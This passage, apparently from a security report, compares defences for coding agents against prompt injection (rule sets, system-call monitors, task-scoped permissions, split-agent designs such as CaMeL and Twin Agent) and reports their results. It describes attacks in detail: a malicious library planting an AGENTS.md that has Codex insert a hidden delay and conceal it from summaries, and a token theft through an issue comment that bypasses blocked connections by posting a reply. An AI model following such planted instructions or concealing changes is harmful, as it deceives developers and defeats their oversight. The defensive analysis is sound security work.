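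| AgentBouncer, rules and a model | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

AgentSpec's rules matched the text of commands. One rule blocked every use of Python, which stopped many attacks but also kept the agent from running ordinary tests. The rules missed most attacks hidden in a malicious tool, because the call to the tool looked harmless.

AgentBouncer checks system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to an address. It uses fixed rules to decide most of them and a language model to decide the rest before they take effect. Without the model, AgentBouncer stopped every attack but also blocked the agent from saving changes to the project, and the agent completed only 8.2% of its tasks. A normal sandbox would allow those changes, so this figure is a poor guide to how much one would reduce task completion.

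With the model, AgentBouncer did much better than the other defences, although it added 47 seconds to a task that normally took about a minute. Most of the successful attacks were minor steps, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who could practise against AgentBouncer might do better.

In 24 attacks, the harm was complete by the time AgentSentinel stopped the program, so operating-system sensors that respond after an event may also act too late.

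Rules can be more precise if they depend on the task. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe a system called CapScope, which works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any files, a separate model call receives only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. The harness turns this prediction into a fixed set of permissions, stored where the agent can't change it.
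3. If the agent gives part of the work to a subagent, the subagent gets only the permissions for that part.
4. A hook checks every tool call against these permissions and refuses anything else.

Suppose a planted test prints an instruction to replace a security key in the source code. The subagent that runs the tests reads the instruction, but it has no permission to edit source code, so the replacement fails. A single set of rules for the whole task couldn't prevent the replacement, because part of the task requires editing source code.

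In tests on five Python repair tasks, injected actions ran in 3 of 75 attempts with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 with three simpler arrangements. Agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the other arrangements. The results are promising, but the test was small. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope still needs a sandbox, because a permitted command such as a test runner can execute any code in the project.

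### Separating untrusted text from control

Red Hat describes a rule that no agent should combine untrusted input, sensitive access and the power to act, which is much like Eljan Mahammadli's advice. Coding agents often need all three, so some researchers split the agent in two instead.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.

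Suppose a user asks an agent to send some notes to a colleague whose address is in a document. An injection in the document can't add a step to the plan, but it might replace the colleague's address with the attacker's. The interpreter therefore checks the labels against a security policy before it sends anything.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attacks succeeded, compared with 41.5% against the undefended agent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival design and allowed CaMeL fewer retries than usual, though they say the original CaMeL paper reported a completion rate of only about 35%.

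Other summaries of the original results are more favorable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL's task performance comparable to that of an undefended agent, while Davidovich and colleagues cite a performance drop of several points and 2.8 times as many tokens. The loss probably depends heavily on the model and the tasks.

CaMeL also suits coding poorly, because it makes its plan before reading anything untrusted. A developer's agent often can't know what to edit until it has read the bug report and run the tests. Hu and colleagues' own design, Twin Agent, tries to solve this by letting a little information through. Write *T* for trusted text, *U* for untrusted text and *I* for the agent's history. An ordinary agent chooses its next action *A* from all three:

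*A* = π(*T*, *U*, *I*)

In Twin Agent, the agent that runs commands never receives *U*. A second agent reads it and passes on a hint, *H*, of at most 100 characters in the coding tests:

*A* = π(*T*, *H*, *I*)

The idea is that a short hint has enough room to give a bug's location but little room for a persuasive attack. A detector also checks each hint.

On 232 bug-fixing tasks with hostile instructions in the bug reports, the ordinary agent followed the instructions 97% of the time. Twin Agent never followed them, and it solved 62.5% of the tasks, about as many as the ordinary agent. A version that allowed no hints solved none. An attack that Hu and colleagues then designed for Twin Agent succeeded in 4.7% of cases. Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

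These are the best published results here for a separated design on coding work, but they cover only one source of untrusted text. The agent that runs commands still reads the project's files and the output of its commands, so an attack in a README or an error message could reach it directly.

### Harmful code inside the project

None of these controls can reliably stop an agent from writing bad code where it is supposed to write code. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance leaves this problem to the user.

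NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack that worked with Codex's internet access off throughout. The red team built a malicious library for the Go programming language and added it to a small project. A developer asked Codex to change the program's greeting. When Codex built the project, the library created an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and not mention it. Codex added the delay, along with a comment with instructions for AI tools to leave it out of summaries.

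OpenAI replied that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised library, because the attacker was already running code in the project. That is a fair point in this case, and an operating-system rule against creating AGENTS.md would also have stopped the attack. But an attacker can request a harmful change in many other ways, including through a bug report.

A sandbox limits what the new code can do while the agent is working, but not after a developer accepts the change and the company runs the program elsewhere. Human review, tests and code scanners then have to find the problem. A detector might help by flagging the instruction that led to the change, particularly if it is as blunt as NVIDIA's.

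### The six events with controls in place

The table shows where each kind of control could interrupt the theft of the access token, and what a detector could add.

| Event | What a control can do | What a detector can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer types the prompt | Fix the agent's permissions before it reads the issue | Little, because the prompt is harmless |
| 2. Agent fetches the issue | Keep the issue away from the agent that runs commands | A warning about the hidden comment |
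| 3. Harness sends the context | Nothing, because the agent needs its model | An alert that identifies the issue |
| 4. Model returns the command | Nothing | An alert about the command |
| 5. Harness runs the command | Refuse the command, or keep the token out of reach | A record linking the command to the issue |
| 6. Child process sends the token | Refuse the connection | An explanation for the refused connection |

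With only NVIDIA's mandatory controls, the command could read the token at event 5, but the connection at event 6 would fail. The attacker could instead tell the agent to post the token as a reply to issue 123. GitHub has to be a permitted destination because the agent fetches the issue from there. The theft would then succeed unless the agent lacked either access to the token or permission to post comments.

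A detector is still useful when the controls work. The security team can't tell from a refused connection why the agent tried to connect, and such refusals are common. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests under the strict policy, about a third of the runs they could check included at least one blocked action, with no attacker involved. An alert about the hidden comment would help the team pick out the refusal caused by the attack. The team could also warn other developers, whose agents might read the same issue with weaker controls.

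Isolation can make this kind of record harder to get. Companies that tried Cowork found that their endpoint security software couldn't inspect Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets them export event logs afterwards, but says this isn't equivalent to live monitoring. When an agent is isolated this way, a hook or gateway may be the only place a security team can watch an attack as it happens.
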